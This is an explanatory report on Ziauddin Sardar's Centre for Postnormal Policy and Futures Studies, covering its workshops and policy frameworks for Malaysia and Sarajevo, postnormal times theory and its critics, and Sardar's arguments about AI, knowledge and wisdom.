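# Ziauddin Sardar's Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies and its work on technology

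## What is the centre, and what does it do?

The Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies (CPPFS) is an international network of futures researchers directed by the British-Pakistani writer Ziauddin Sardar. It aims to promote "futures literacy", roughly the skill of thinking about more than one possible future, and it most wants to reach marginalised peoples and Muslim societies. Its members write books, run workshops and put on exhibitions. They have also helped to write two policy frameworks, one with Anwar Ibrahim, now prime minister of Malaysia, and one for the education ministry of Sarajevo Canton in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

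Futures studies is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferred futures. It took shape in the second half of the twentieth century. According to CPPFS (2026), practitioners make forecasts, but they also look for risks and opportunities and try to influence which future arrives. "Postnormal times" is Sardar's name for the present, when old orthodoxies are dying and new ones have not yet emerged. He attributes the resulting confusion to complexity, chaos and contradictions. He adapted the name from "post-normal science", Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz's term for science done when facts are uncertain and decisions urgent.

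Sardar came from Pakistan to Hackney, in East London, as a child. He studied physics and information science, reported on science for *Nature* and *New Scientist*, worked in television and wrote a column for the *New Statesman*. CPPFS's *Ziauddin Sardar*, his official biography, credits him with more than sixty books, on subjects from Islamic studies to science policy and art criticism. His editorship of *Futures*, one of the leading journals in futures studies, is probably the part of his career that matters most to the centre. He now edits *Critical Muslim*, a quarterly.

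### Founding

The centre began at East-West University in Chicago, where, according to the timeline on Ziauddin Sardar's website, he set up a "Centre for Policy and Future Studies" well before he took over *Futures* in 1999. The name did not yet include "postnormal". Accounts differ on what happened next. CPPFS's *History* dates the change into an international network to 2010, the year Sardar published the paper "Welcome to Postnormal Times". His own timeline lists the founding of CPPFS after that paper, next to *Critical Muslim* and a British Museum exhibition on the Hajj that opened in 2012. CPPFS's *Ziauddin Sardar*, a profile on the centre's project site, says he has been director since 2013, and other accounts put the relaunch under the present name in 2014.

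These dates may not conflict, since a loose network could have formed in 2010 and acquired its name and formal director over the next few years. The centre's name also varies. A reading list on the same project site, CPPFS's *Postnormal Times Theory*, gives the publisher of a 2016 book as the "Centre for Policy and Future Studies (CPPFS)", which combines the old name with the new initials.

The sources also disagree about how long Sardar edited *Futures*. The centre's history gives thirteen years, while his biography gives 1999 to 2013, which is fifteen years counting both end years. The history also says he developed the idea of postnormal times after his editorship. That cannot be quite right, because the founding paper appeared in *Futures* in June 2010, while he was still editor. Its publication in a journal he edited doesn't count against the argument, but it is weaker evidence of outside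 approval than it would normally be.

### People

Job titles at the centre vary by date and source. CPPFS's *About* lists John A. Sweeney as co-founder and Jordi Serra del Pino as deputy director. Sweeney was deputy director when he led a workshop for the futures unit of the Bibliotheca Alexandrina in Egypt, and a profile for a 2017 exhibition in Antwerp also gives him that title. He and Sardar wrote the paper on the centre's scenario method. Serra del Pino teaches at Blanquerna, part of Ramon Llull University in Barcelona, where he coordinates a master's degree in global security and anticipatory intelligence. UNO Magazine's *Jordi Serra del Pino* lists him as the centre's research director. Mohammad Abdul Aziz is another former deputy director.

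C Scott Jordan, a political scientist who lives in Malaysia, is the centre's executive assistant director and deputy editor of *Critical Muslim*. Liam Mayo, of the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, and Linda Hyökki are fellows. The senior fellows include Shamim Miah, who spent years in youth and community work in Oldham, in the north of England, as well as Maya Van Leemput, Wendy Schultz and Christopher Burr Jones. (A different Chris Jones contributed to the second volume of *The Postnormal Times Reader*.) The group is small, and these names recur in nearly all the books, articles and workshops described below.

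In February 2025 Anwar launched the International Institute of Futures Studies (IIFS) at the International Islamic University Malaysia. The Muslim Institute's *Ziauddin Sardar* lists Sardar as director of both IIFS and the centre. In a notice for a talk by Sardar and Jordan, the Association of Professional Futurists announced that Jordan would start work at IIFS that summer (APF, 2025). The centre and IIFS already publish together.

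### Books and their publisher

CPPFS's *Publications* lists nine books, seven of them published or co-published by the International Institute of Islamic Thought (IIIT), a research institute headquartered in Virginia. IIIT has also sponsored workshops in Istanbul and Sarajevo, hosted online discussions of the theory through its East and South East Asian office, and produced short versions of several of the books.

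Sardar's *The Postnormal Times Reader*, the basic collection, gathers the main papers on the theory's origins, concepts and methods and adds applications to science, religion, cinema, government and the European Union. The centre dates the book to 2016. The IIIT edition followed in 2019 and a shortened version in 2020, so citations use all three years. In 2024 IIIT published *The Postnormal Times Reader Volume 2*, with Miah and Jordan among its editors. It moves further towards education and culture, with chapters on museums, mathematics teaching, drama and the idea of expertise, and includes an essay by Sardar on time.

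A fair amount of this material has appeared in two or three places. Sardar's "The smog of ignorance" was published in *Futures* in 2020 and again as a chapter of Volume 2. Mayo and Miah's "Zombie disciplines" came out in a journal in 2021 and is also in Volume 2. Both phrases appear in the publisher's description of IIIT's *Emerging Epistemologies* (2022), a collection edited by Sardar with an afterword by Anwar Ibrahim. Its contributors argue that what counts as knowledge depends on the worldview and culture of the society that produces it, and they apply the point to digital life, universities and metaphysics. This book is the closest of all the centre's books to its later writing on artificial intelligence (AI).

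CPPFS's *Muslim Societies in Postnormal Times* (2019), edited by Sardar, Serra del Pino and Jordan, grew out of workshops in Kuala Lumpur, Istanbul and Sarajevo that began in 2015. It follows the order of a workshop, starting with current trends, which the editors think lead to bad outcomes, then moving to emerging issues that might open other paths, and ending with scenarios. A revised edition from 2025 also covers the Covid-19 pandemic.

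The newest titles are three introductions. Sardar's *An Introduction to Futures Studies* covers the field's history and basic methods and treats the study of the future as something that can empower or colonise people. In CPPFS's *An Introduction to Islamic Futures*, Sardar and Mirza Sarajkić look for thinking about the future in the Qur'an, the sayings of the Prophet, and the work of classical scholars such as al-Farabi and ibn Khaldun. Mayo's *An Introduction to Postnormal Times Theory* (2026) is the most accessible way into the theory itself. It opens with the evening of 18 April 1930, when a BBC newsreader announced that there was no news and the station filled the slot with piano music. Mayo sets this beside the headlines of 18 April 2024 and *Shaun of the Dead*, a comedy whose hero walks to the shop without noticing that zombies have overrun London. Later chapters cover the theory,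 its tools and possible ways out of postnormal times.

The other two titles are the policy frameworks for Malaysia and Sarajevo. Institut Darul Ehsan, in the state of Selangor, published the Malaysian framework, and the centre published the Sarajevo one with a local foundation.

### Journals

Sardar edited *Futures* and remains a consulting editor there, but he did not edit the *Journal of Futures Studies*, a separate journal with a similar name. That journal published Mayo's article *The Postnormal Condition* (2020), which links the present crisis of knowledge to digital culture. There is no sign of a formal tie between the *Journal of Futures Studies* and the centre.

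*World Futures Review* has a closer connection to the centre. Van Leemput, Hyökki and Jones (*Postnormal Matters*, 2021) guest-edited its June 2021 special issue on the theory, and the first five articles all have at least one author from the centre. *Critical Muslim* is another regular outlet. One issue in early 2019 carried essays by Sardar, Serra del Pino, Jones, Jordan, Hyökki and Van Leemput. Academic journals publish this work, but the editors and authors are often the same people or close colleagues, so readers who want an independent assessment have to look elsewhere.

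### Workshops and games

The centre teaches mainly through workshops. The standard course has three parts spread over a year: an introduction to futures studies, an advanced course, and an introduction to postnormal times. CPPFS recommends about twenty hours for each part, usually over two and a half days, and tailors the content to the host. Academics, students and people with no background in the field attend.

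An IIIT programme for a weekend on education in Turkey shows what participants do. They start with the history of Turkish education and a map of the current system. On the second day they discuss trends and write a first set of scenarios. Then they look at emerging issues, draw a "futures wheel", a diagram that traces the consequences of a change outwards, and write a second set. On the third day they turn to postnormal times theory and a session called "Searching for the Unthought", then write a third set. The three rounds seem to match the three tomorrows, the centre's method for sorting futures by how far they depart from present assumptions. CPPFS's *Istanbul 2019* (2019), the fourth workshop that the centre and IIIT had held in the city, was also about higher education in Turkey.

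The best available account of whether the training works comes from the trainers. In *Postnormal Praxis Putting Postnormal Concepts to Work* (2021), Mayo, Serra del Pino and Jones look back on years of running these sessions and report "interesting and insightful outcomes". The paper is a useful record of practice, but it does not measure whether participants later planned better than, or differently from, people who had never attended.

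The centre also teaches through games. In the "City Game", by Jones, Schultz and Van Leemput, each player takes a role in a town, and the group must share a strained water supply while disruptions arrive. Afterwards the players discuss which parts of the experience were postnormal. CPPFS's *Performing the Postnormal* reports that conferences around the world have used the game. An earlier board game, "Polylogue", is named after the centre's word for a discussion among many perspectives. It was part of an exhibition in Antwerp that ran from April to September 2017, according to Ensembles' *Centre for Postnormal Policy & Futures Studies* (2017).

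### Exhibitions

The centre's exhibition has travelled from Antwerp to Barcelona (2018) and Kuala Lumpur (2023 and 2024), with local artists adding a section at each stop. One part is a timeline on two large pillars that shows how the meanings of concepts such as truth, identity, science and medicine have changed from period to period. The timeline has more than fifty such entries, according to CPPFS's *The Postnormal Times Exhibition*. In the version on the project site, the technology entry runs from "Science makes work easier" in the first period to "AI, Human-Machine Synthesis" in the last.

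Visitors also pick an emerging issue, such as artificial moral agents (machines that make ethical choices), DNA editing or weaponised code, and name a value that might help society cope with it. They then decide which of three animals the issue resembles: a black elephant (a likely danger that people ignore), a black swan (an event outside expectations) or a black jellyfish (a familiar thing that escalates in unexpected ways). CPPFS's *The Postnormal Times Exhibit* describes how their answers are shown on a large screen for others to read. It is a good exercise because visitors have to commit to a judgement about a technology and defend it with a reason, but it collects opinions and cannot test whether the classifications are right.

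The 2024 show in Kuala Lumpur was much bigger and more political. It occupied a floor of the Berjaya Times Square shopping complex from 26 May to 10 November, with free entry, and Berjaya's *The Postnormal Times Madani Exhibition* (2024) records that Anwar Ibrahim opened it. The show was partly meant to explain his government's policy framework to the public. Sardar's own quarterly, Critical Muslim, published a long and admiring account, *Ready or Not*.

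### SCRIPT and MADANI in Malaysia

That policy framework is the centre's largest claim to influence. Sardar's connection with Anwar goes back decades; he was a special adviser when Anwar was education minister and later deputy prime minister. In 2022, while Anwar was in opposition, *SCRIPT for a Better Malaysia* was published under his name, with the copyright shared between him and the centre. The letters stand for sustainability, care and compassion, respect, innovation, prosperity and trust. On its homepage, *There is no such thing as 'the future'*, the centre describes the work as a joint project for use once Anwar became prime minister.

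He took office that November. Two months later he launched "MADANI", which New Straits Times' *Madani nation towards restoring Malaysia's dignity and glory* (2023) explained as the Malay acronym for SCRIPT, printing the framework alongside. In 2025 Anwar said publicly that futures studies had influenced both, as reported in Bernama's *PM Anwar Launches IIFS, Aims To Elevate IIUM As Global Leader* (2025). These outside sources give good support to CPPFS's description of SCRIPT as the official framework of his government. However, the word *madani* was used in Malaysian politics long before the centre's project, and Anwar's supporters kept using it after his dismissal from government in 1998. The centre also claims only that the government adopted SCRIPT. Showing that the centre affected policy would require evidence of a budget or law that came out differently because of the framework.

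In the innovation chapter of *SCRIPT for a Better Malaysia*, Anwar Ibrahim (2022) argues that innovation should have a purpose beyond novelty, on the grounds that the Malay words for it contain the idea of deliberate design. His stated aim is for Malaysia to contribute to the digital revolution instead of mainly consuming its products. He proposes that schools teach coding from the primary years and that rural areas get technology colleges and fast internet. A semi-government body would finance start-ups, and businesses that innovate with no regard for human dignity would lose their tax concessions.

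AI is discussed mainly in relation to work and law. The introduction warns of losses from AI and automation but says that foresight and preparation can keep them small. The innovation chapter calls for new legal rights and protections that take account of self-driving vehicles, malpractice by service robots and the spread of AI. The prosperity chapter proposes legal safeguards for workers whom robots might replace, a category of "crimes against the future" for serious harm to later generations, and a futures unit inside the national statistics department.

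The postnormal part of the innovation chapter comes at the end, where the policies are checked against a list of complexity, contradictions, chaos and simultaneity. Under "chaos", the government is to keep assessing the disruptive potential of many technologies, from machine learning, robotics and genetic engineering to cryptocurrencies and "Management by AI". This is sensible, and not every government had thought of it in 2022. But the technologies are not ranked by priority, and minor disruptions are not separated from catastrophic ones. The chapter proposes rural innovation centres, a revival of the Cyberjaya technology city, a delegation to study innovation abroad and a merger of existing innovation offices, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for the assessment.

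Sardar and Jordan have since presented MADANI to professional futurists as a model for other countries and for regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Sardar is highly regarded in Malaysia. An opinion piece in the Malay Mail (2026) credited thinkers like him with decades of work on the country's role as a bridge between civilisations.

### SAFER in Sarajevo

The centre proposed a similar exercise for schools in Sarajevo Canton, citing the Malaysian project as a success to build on. Academics, community leaders and students had already spent three days on the canton's education policy at a workshop in March 2019, recorded in CPPFS's *Sarajevo 2019* (2019). For the later project, the team surveyed the literature on educational reform, then chose five values as the basis for a plan: sustainability, awareness, futures literacy, ethics and resilience, or SAFER. Jones,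 Sardar and Jordan wrote the resulting book. CPPFS states that the canton has put reforms suggested by the project into law, but does not name them.

Some of the reception was hostile. The cantonal ministry posted a Bosnian translation in the last week of 2023, and within weeks Veličković (2024) attacked it in *Crazy, Confused, Post-Normal*, published in the education magazine *Školegijum*. Much of his piece is mockery. He compares the three authors to a faith healer who once sold tickets in Sarajevo, and he admits that he can't always tell whether the authors or the translator made a passage unclear. His complaints about process are more serious. He wrote that the public did not know why the minister had entrusted education strategy to the Mulalić Foundation, which a construction company had set up in 2022, rather than to the University of Sarajevo. He also complained that there had been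 no public debate, and that teachers already working on a curriculum reform were left to wonder what their work had been for.

He also asked where SAFER had been tried and with what results. He found no answer in the document, only an invitation to take "a step into the unknown". A defender could reply that any new programme lacks a track record, and that the 2019 workshop shows earlier local involvement. But schools can try an idea in a few classrooms first and compare the results. The complaint about participation is especially awkward for this centre because one of the principles in the SAFER document is the polylogue, a conversation in which every perspective is supposed to be present on its own terms.

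## How does postnormal times theory work, and what do its critics say?

The theory behind the Malaysian and Sarajevo frameworks grew out of an argument about scientific advice. In the early 1990s Funtowicz, a mathematician, and Ravetz, a philosopher of science, noticed that governments kept asking scientists questions that research could not settle in time. Post-normal science was meant for these cases, which usually also involved disputed values and high stakes.

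Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), the cattle disease that spread through British herds in the 1980s, fits this description well. Advisers had to weigh the cost of mass slaughter against a small chance that people would catch the disease, years before anyone knew whether they would. Doctors confirmed a human form in 1996, and by February 2009 it had killed 164 people in Britain. For problems like this, Mayo explains, Funtowicz and Ravetz recommended an "extended peer community", in which everyone with a legitimate stake would help judge the quality of the evidence and local knowledge would count alongside published research.

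In *Welcome to postnormal times* (2010), Sardar applied the idea to almost everything else. He had first given the article as a lecture in London in October 2009, a year after the banking collapse and during the swine flu pandemic. He argued that what Funtowicz and Ravetz had written about science was now equally true of "society as a whole". This is a bigger step than it looks, because post-normal science is a label for particular decisions, and anyone can check whether a given decision fits it. Sardar used the label for a whole age, so he needed to explain why so many problems had started to resemble BSE at the same time.

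### Complexity, chaos and contradictions

Sardar explains postnormal times through the three Cs. Complexity means that problems are connected, so nobody can solve one in isolation. Swine flu was a medical problem, but Sardar also linked it to intensive pig farming, the demand for cheap meat and air travel. He also drew on the philosopher Paul Cilliers, who argued that any model of a complex system has to leave something out, and that the missing part keeps interacting with the rest in ways the model can't show.

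Chaos means that small changes can have very large effects. The usual mechanism is positive feedback, where an effect strengthens its own cause. In September 2000 a small group of British truckers used mobile phones to move their fuel protest quickly from depot to depot, and nearly brought the country to a halt. Sardar (2015), in *Postnormal Times Revisited*, added the example of the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A small price change in one futures contract spread through networks of trading programs, and the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points in minutes before rising again just as fast.

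Contradictions are opposed tendencies that exist together. Sardar identified two. He argued that change is accelerating while class privilege and extreme poverty hardly move, and that knowledge is growing while people are more ignorant than ever, partly because they have too much information to sort. His evidence for acceleration comes from two fast-moving fields, which can't show that change in general is speeding up. He compared the fifteen years it took to sequence HIV with the 31 days for the SARS virus, and he wrote that information technology doubles in power every year and would therefore grow a billionfold in 25 years. Twenty-five doublings actually give an increase of about 34 million times, though the error does little harm to his argument.

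The four Ss came later, to describe this kind of change. In Mayo's account, speed is how fast things change and scope is how widely, often across the whole globe. Scale is how far a change reaches down into communities and individual lives, and simultaneity is many changes happening at once. Together they make the three Cs overlap, which produces a postnormal situation. The mix varies from case to case. Mayo is less clear about what causes what, since he describes the Cs in one place as the forces that drive change and in another as its result. He also calls scope and scale subjective, which makes it hard to say whether either is increasing.

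### Uncertainty and ignorance

The overlap of the three Cs leaves people uncertain and ignorant. *The Three Tomorrows of Postnormal Times* (Sardar and Sweeney, 2016) divides both conditions into three grades. Under surface uncertainty, people know the direction of change but can't estimate its size or probability. Under shallow uncertainty, so many futures are possible that people can say little even about the direction. Under deep uncertainty, they know neither the direction nor the size of change, and their worldview is too limited for them to understand what is happening.

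Plain ignorance is a gap in knowledge that learning can fill. For example, a government that wants to build on some land can find out why residents object. Vincible ignorance can't be overcome yet, because the answer lies in the future. Sardar and Sweeney gave the long-term effects of genetically modified food as an example. Invincible ignorance is ignorance that people don't know they have. It comes from the "unthought", which is whatever lies so far outside a culture's assumptions that nobody considers it.

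Sardar and Sweeney borrowed "vincible" and "invincible" from Catholic ethics and changed the meanings. In the older usage, vincible ignorance is ignorance that a person could have overcome with reasonable effort and may be to blame for. Mayo restores that meaning and adds the point about future knowledge. His main example, a poor child in a rural area with bad schools, fits neither definition, because the knowledge already exists and the child has done nothing wrong. He also defines shallow uncertainty as knowing the rough direction of change but not its consequences, which is close to what Sardar and Sweeney call surface uncertainty. These discrepancies matter because the centre's scenario method depends on telling the grades of ignorance and uncertainty apart.

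### How normality hides change

Postnormal times theory uses the "manufactured normalcy field", an idea from the writer Venkatesh Rao, to explain why most people get through the day without noticing the changes it describes. People make new things feel familiar by comparing them with old ones. They call a pocket computer a phone, and they understood Facebook as a school yearbook. Airline passengers travel at 500 miles an hour but feel little that an ancestor would not have felt on a boat. Sardar and Sweeney added a political element, arguing that media and technology companies also shape what counts as normal. Mayo treats the field as neutral in itself, a way of adapting that may need adjustment when change is fast.

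Four terms describe what happens as the field stops working. The first two, creep and burst, refer to the system. During creep, a system becomes more connected and contradictory while still seeming to function. A burst is the point at which it turns chaotic, as the financial system did in 2008. The other two, lag and tilt, refer to what people notice. Lag is denial or slow recognition of a change already under way. Tilt, which is in Mayo's book but not in the 2016 paper, is the jolt of finding out, such as learning that an online friend has been using a false identity.

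Creep is the most practical of the four. Sardar and Sweeney split it into three phases and give different advice for each. While a complex system still works normally, policymakers should remove connections it doesn't need. Once positive feedback starts, they should try to block it and deal with the contradictions behind it. After chaos takes over, they can do very little. The flash crash illustrates the middle phase. The exchange had circuit breakers to halt trading, but they operated only until 2.30 pm, and the worst of the fall came later.

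Lag is the weakest category, because an analyst can use it only after deciding who is right. That is easy for climate change denial, but Mayo also includes bankers who doubt the importance of cryptocurrencies and people who resist a universal basic income. Both of those questions are still disputed, and calling one side "lag" assumes that side is wrong.

### The three tomorrows

Sardar and Sweeney built their scenario method because they thought existing methods relied too much on plausibility. They argued that what sounds plausible depends on what people already accept. They gave each of the three tomorrows its own type of uncertainty, type of ignorance and animal.

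| Tomorrow | Rough time span | Uncertainty | Ignorance | Animal | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended present | Next 5 to 10 years | Surface | Plain | Black elephant | Which obvious danger are we ignoring? |
| Familiar futures | 10 to 20 years | Shallow | Vincible | Black swan | What do people think could never happen? |
| Unthought futures | Beyond 20 years | Deep | Invincible | Black jellyfish | Which small thing could escalate quickly? |

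The extended present consists of trends already in motion. Sardar and Sweeney mention a magazine editor who boasted of having predicted Apple's "iWatch" four years early. Wearable computers were an established trend by then, so the forecast was easy, though he got the name wrong. Familiar futures come from images of the future that people already have, mostly from advertising, corporate visions and science fiction. Unthought futures lie outside those images and can be explored only through imagination.

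In practice, a group starts by using the available information to form hypotheses about the trends. If the information falls short, the group asks whether more data would help. If uncertainty keeps growing, it asks which lines of research might produce an answer and how long they would take. If the situation is already chaotic, it must ask whether its basic assumptions are wrong. At each stage, the group looks for the matching animal and decides whose perspectives are missing from the discussion. The dates of the three tomorrows are flexible, and all three can affect the present at once, so the group is supposed to consider all of them throughout.

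This routine is sensible because it makes people identify what kind of ignorance they are dealing with before they commission another study. The pairings in the table are less convincing. Sardar and Sweeney describe both invincible ignorance and black swans as "unknown unknowns", but they put black swans in the middle row with vincible ignorance. The bottom row has black jellyfish, which are "unknown knowns", or things people wrongly think they understand. By Sardar and Sweeney's own definitions, black swans belong in the bottom row with invincible ignorance.

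### Covid-19 as a worked example

Jones, Serra del Pino and Mayo called Covid-19 a "perfect postnormal storm". Mayo uses the phrase again in his introduction, where he mentions the pandemic under most of the theory's headings.

The pandemic showed all four Ss. The virus went from local outbreak to global emergency within six months, reached almost every household and disrupted health, work, travel and politics together. Its complexity showed in the unplanned side effects of lockdowns. Global carbon dioxide emissions fell by 7 per cent in 2020, Los Angeles had some of the cleanest air of any big city, and fish returned to the canals of Venice. The main contradiction was between individual rights and collective wellbeing, in the disputes over lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Mayo classes the episode as a burst.

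At least the lower two grades of ignorance are also useful here. People who didn't know that masks and distancing reduced transmission were in plain ignorance, and public information could help them. In early 2020 nobody knew how to treat the disease, but this ignorance was vincible, and research overcame some of it. The disease's long-term effects took longer to learn. Vaccines brought surface uncertainty, because they clearly lowered the risk of infection but nobody could say by how much or for how long. A health ministry could act on these distinctions, since each kind of ignorance or uncertainty requires a different response.

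Mayo illustrates invincible ignorance with the pandemic, writing that beforehand many people did not know they were ignorant of the risks of a global health crisis. Elsewhere he names a global pandemic as a typical black elephant. If experts had been giving warnings, the knowledge existed, and the public's ignorance was plain rather than invincible. Mayo allows for this by saying that one event can be a different animal from different perspectives. That is fine in a workshop, where the point is to argue over the label, but it's a problem for anyone who wants the label to guide policy. A black elephant requires action on existing warnings, while an unthought danger requires new ways of thinking.

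### The critics and Sardar's replies

Other futures researchers raised three early objections in *Futures* in 2011. Sardar answered them in 2015, and this section describes their views as he reported them.

Rakesh Kapoor argued that postnormal times is a Western idea. He wrote that the world looks different from New Delhi and that modernity has hardly touched large parts of India. Many villages had no reliable electricity, water or health care. Sardar replied that the theory is neither Western nor Eastern, since the two are now thoroughly mixed, and that India can't escape financial shocks or climate change. He also conceded that postnormality is uneven. A system becomes postnormal only if it has networks, complexity, positive feedback and contradictions, so some places are not yet postnormal.

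The concession is the best part of this reply, because it gives a reason why a poor and isolated village might not fit the theory. But it contradicts Sardar's sweeping claim in 2010 that all that was normal "has now evaporated". It also doesn't answer Kapoor's deeper point. The "normal times" of Sardar's original article have steady growth, trusted banks, effective politicians and close-knit communities where children's futures are secure. That is a flattering picture of post-war Britain, and most people in rural India never lived in such conditions.

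Sam Cole made fun of the three Cs. When people lack an "empirical connection between ideas", he suggested, they theorise in alliterative triads, a habit he traced back to the Black Death. Sardar answered that alliteration helps people to remember an argument, and that decades of research on post-normal science supply the evidence. He is right about the alliteration, which proves nothing either way. (His colleagues went on to add four Ss.)

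The reply on evidence fails. Research on post-normal science concerns decisions like the one on BSE, and it can't show that a whole era has changed. The rest of Sardar's evidence is a long list of dramatic events, including Bitcoin's price swings, an Icelandic volcano that grounded flights and the sudden fame of Malala Yousafzai. Any decade would yield such a list. To support the theory, he would have to show, by comparing periods, that small disturbances now spread further or faster than they used to. This may well be true of finance and air travel, but he doesn't make the comparison. Mayo writes that the 2015 article "silenced the critics" and piled up evidence, but the article gives many examples without comparing periods.

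Cole also thought that humanity had enough "latent reserves of knowledge" to solve its problems, as it had before. Sardar fairly objected that past success doesn't guarantee future success, but he went much further in arguing that established disciplines are "not fit for the purpose of postnormal times". That view is hard to square with Covid-19, when conventional virology and clinical trials produced vaccines within a year and much of the failure in responding to the pandemic was political.

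Jay Gary's criticism was friendlier. He thought the theory needed more work and a robust framework, and Sardar agreed. The three tomorrows paper followed within a year, so the centre has done more to meet this objection than any other, although the shifting definitions show that the framework is still loose. Gary had also suggested that the world had entered an "Omega phase", an ecologist's term for the collapse stage of a system's cycle. Sardar rejected this and said he had chosen his own term to avoid apocalyptic tones. Gary's reading was understandable, since Sardar's 2010 article had warned that the next crisis could "spell the end of civilisation as we know it".

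### Could evidence count against the theory?

Sardar accepts that a theory "ought to have some predictive element", and his 2015 warning that an unknown virus could spread around the world at frightening speed proved correct. But public health experts were saying the same, so the warning doesn't show that the theory adds anything to their work. He also wrote that capitalism would in time reach the edge of chaos, and then either collapse or turn into a better order. This forecast is much harder to check because it has no date and allows two opposite outcomes, so almost any future would fit it.

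Other parts of the theory also accommodate contrary evidence. Rapid change supports it, but so does stagnation, because the contrast between them is one of the contradictions it describes. Mayo extends this with what he calls the paradox of postnormal times, that everything is both better and worse than ever before. He treats data on falling poverty and disease as examples of the paradox, though they might have seriously challenged a theory of deepening crisis. Doubt that normality has ended can itself be explained as lag.

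Mayo wants a theory with a predictive element, but a few pages later he wants one that offers no "rigid predictions" and helps people to sense what is emerging. These aims can be compatible. Seismologists, for example, can't give the date of the next earthquake, but they can say which faults are most dangerous, and those assessments can turn out to be wrong.

Sardar and Sweeney come closest to such a claim when they write that a system with complexity, interconnection, visible contradictions and routes for positive feedback will probably become postnormal. Researchers could test this by scoring a few dozen systems, such as payment networks, power grids and hospital supply chains, on the four factors today, agreeing in advance on what would count as a burst, and checking after ten years whether the high-scoring systems had broken down more often. The test would need thresholds and a time limit,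 which the 2016 paper doesn't set. Sardar and Sweeney promised a series of case studies to demonstrate the method. Ten years later, Mayo's main examples of a burst are the 2008 crash, the Arab Spring and Covid-19, all chosen after the outcome was known.

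## What does Sardar say about AI, knowledge and wisdom?

Sardar's fullest account of AI comes near the end of *The smog of ignorance* (Sardar, 2020), an article about wisdom. In it, he uses the three grades of ignorance from postnormal times theory to examine what happens to knowledge when computers gather and sort most of it. He first gave the article as a lecture in Kuala Lumpur in November 2019, when the Association of Muslim Social Scientists presented him with a lifetime achievement award. *Futures*, the journal Sardar used to edit, received and accepted the text on the same day in April 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Given the same-day acceptance, outside reviewers probably had little influence on it.

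### Ackoff's hierarchy

Sardar starts from a four-level scheme that the management consultant Russell Ackoff published in 1989: data, information, knowledge and wisdom. In Ackoff's example, census takers collect data, and the Census Bureau turns the data into published tables, which are information. A planner who uses the tables to explain why a town is losing its young families has knowledge. Deciding whether to keep the town's half-empty school open takes wisdom, because the decision depends on what is worth keeping.

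Ackoff thought computers could handle every level except wisdom. He distinguished efficiency, which machines can automate, from effectiveness, which means doing the right thing. A program could find the cheapest bus routes to a school in the next town, but it couldn't determine whether closing the local school was right. He wrote that wisdom "involves the exercise of judgment" and that computer systems would never generate it.

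Sardar mentions several critics who find the scheme too simple or its boundaries too vague, but he keeps it as a template. He adds ignorance, which Ackoff left out, drawing partly on classical Muslim scholars. He cites a count of more than 500 definitions of knowledge among them. Al-Sijistani, al-Ghazali and ibn Khaldun treated ignorance as a limit of reason. Al-Ghazali also held that true knowledge changes the person who has it, and that people still need wisdom to tell right from wrong. Al-Farabi defined wisdom as excellence in working out how to reach a great and worthy good. This is close to Ackoff's view a thousand years later, since both made the choice of ends central.

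### From big data to "trigoxic" knowledge

Sardar shows how data have changed by comparing a page of an old atlas with Google Maps. The atlas page shows every reader the same names and symbols. Google Maps adds the weather, journey times and nearby shops, tracks the user's location and updates almost instantly. Big data also includes things that nobody used to count as data. Online shops record behaviour, software detects moods in photographs and videos, and clicks replace surveys of people's attitudes. Fake accounts, conspiracy theories and racist jokes are included too, and nothing in the process separates them from facts, so Sardar considers big data a store of plain ignorance.

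Sardar argues that at the next level, computers organise data so quickly that the line between data and information disappears. Companies buy and sell the result, which shows correlations but not causes. He worries that such correlations can seem to prove almost anything. For example, if police search one ethnic group more often than others, they will find more offences in that group, and a program trained on the records may then recommend searching it even more.

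Sardar's point about correlation is good, but he undercuts it with a badly chosen example. To show the power of big data, he quotes a claim that Google could track flu from search terms about as well as official figures did. Google's failure to do so in the winter of 2012–13, when its estimates were roughly double the official ones, would have supported his argument better. The company stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

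Knowledge in this system becomes what Sardar calls "trigoxic", a mixture of true and toxic knowledge inside a "smog" of invincible ignorance. The true part is objective knowledge in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, meaning claims that have survived attempts to refute them. The toxic part combines plain and vincible ignorance with technologies he considers dangerous.

Sardar's examples of vincible ignorance include racist algorithms, autonomous weapons, attempts to create a perfect human being or to cheat death, and the deliberate creation of chaos for political gain. (He puts the weapons under vincible ignorance in his summary but under toxic knowledge in the main text.) Racist algorithms fit the label because effort can overcome the ignorance. A developer can compare a program's error rates for different groups, find the bias and often reduce it. Autonomous weapons fit badly because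 their designers need a great deal of accurate knowledge, and the main objection is to what the weapons do. Sardar treats a moral disagreement as a mistake about facts when he calls these weapons a form of ignorance.

Sardar treats AI as the main producer of knowledge. He writes that it works only from patterns and correlations, and that people may never find out how it reaches its decisions. In 2020 he expected scientists to keep testing hypotheses in laboratories. In his 2022 introduction to *Emerging Epistemologies*, published by IIIT, he predicted that people would have "increasingly little or no part in generating new knowledge". He gave no new evidence for this much stronger forecast.

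### Could a machine be wise?

In the 2020 article, Sardar says a wise person must cope with complexity, contradictions and chaos, recognise several kinds of ignorance, and step outside the dominant ways of thinking. He doubts that any individual can do all this, so he asks whether AI could do it instead.

The philosopher Jason Swartwood had compared wisdom to the decision-making skill of experts in fields such as firefighting. Sardar reasons that if wisdom is only expert judgement based on experience, then AI is "perfectly suitable" for the job. He rejects that definition, so he isn't committed to the conclusion. But he still concedes too much, because he goes on to argue that AI absorbs the prejudices of its makers and its data, and a biased system would be a poor expert as well as an unwise one.

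The evidence of bias is mixed. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, a clear case of a system failing people its makers hadn't properly tested it on. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist and misogynistic messages within hours of its launch in March 2016, but users had set out to provoke it, so its makers' prejudices explain little of what it posted. Sardar also sees a sign of Western paternalism in engineers' naming of language models after *Sesame Street* characters. ELMo, BERT and ERNIE were named this way, but GPT-2, which he also lists, was not.

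He then asks how anyone would measure a machine's wisdom. Psychologists study wisdom by having people rate adjectives, nominate wise individuals or judge fictional characters. Since people do the judging in every case, Sardar concludes that wisdom is "essentially a human attribute". This doesn't follow, because people can also judge qualities in things that aren't human. He also cites a 2018 workshop at which researchers invented summaries of papers from 2068 and came away with a "gut feeling" that wisdom is found mainly in humans, but this only shows what the participants already thought.

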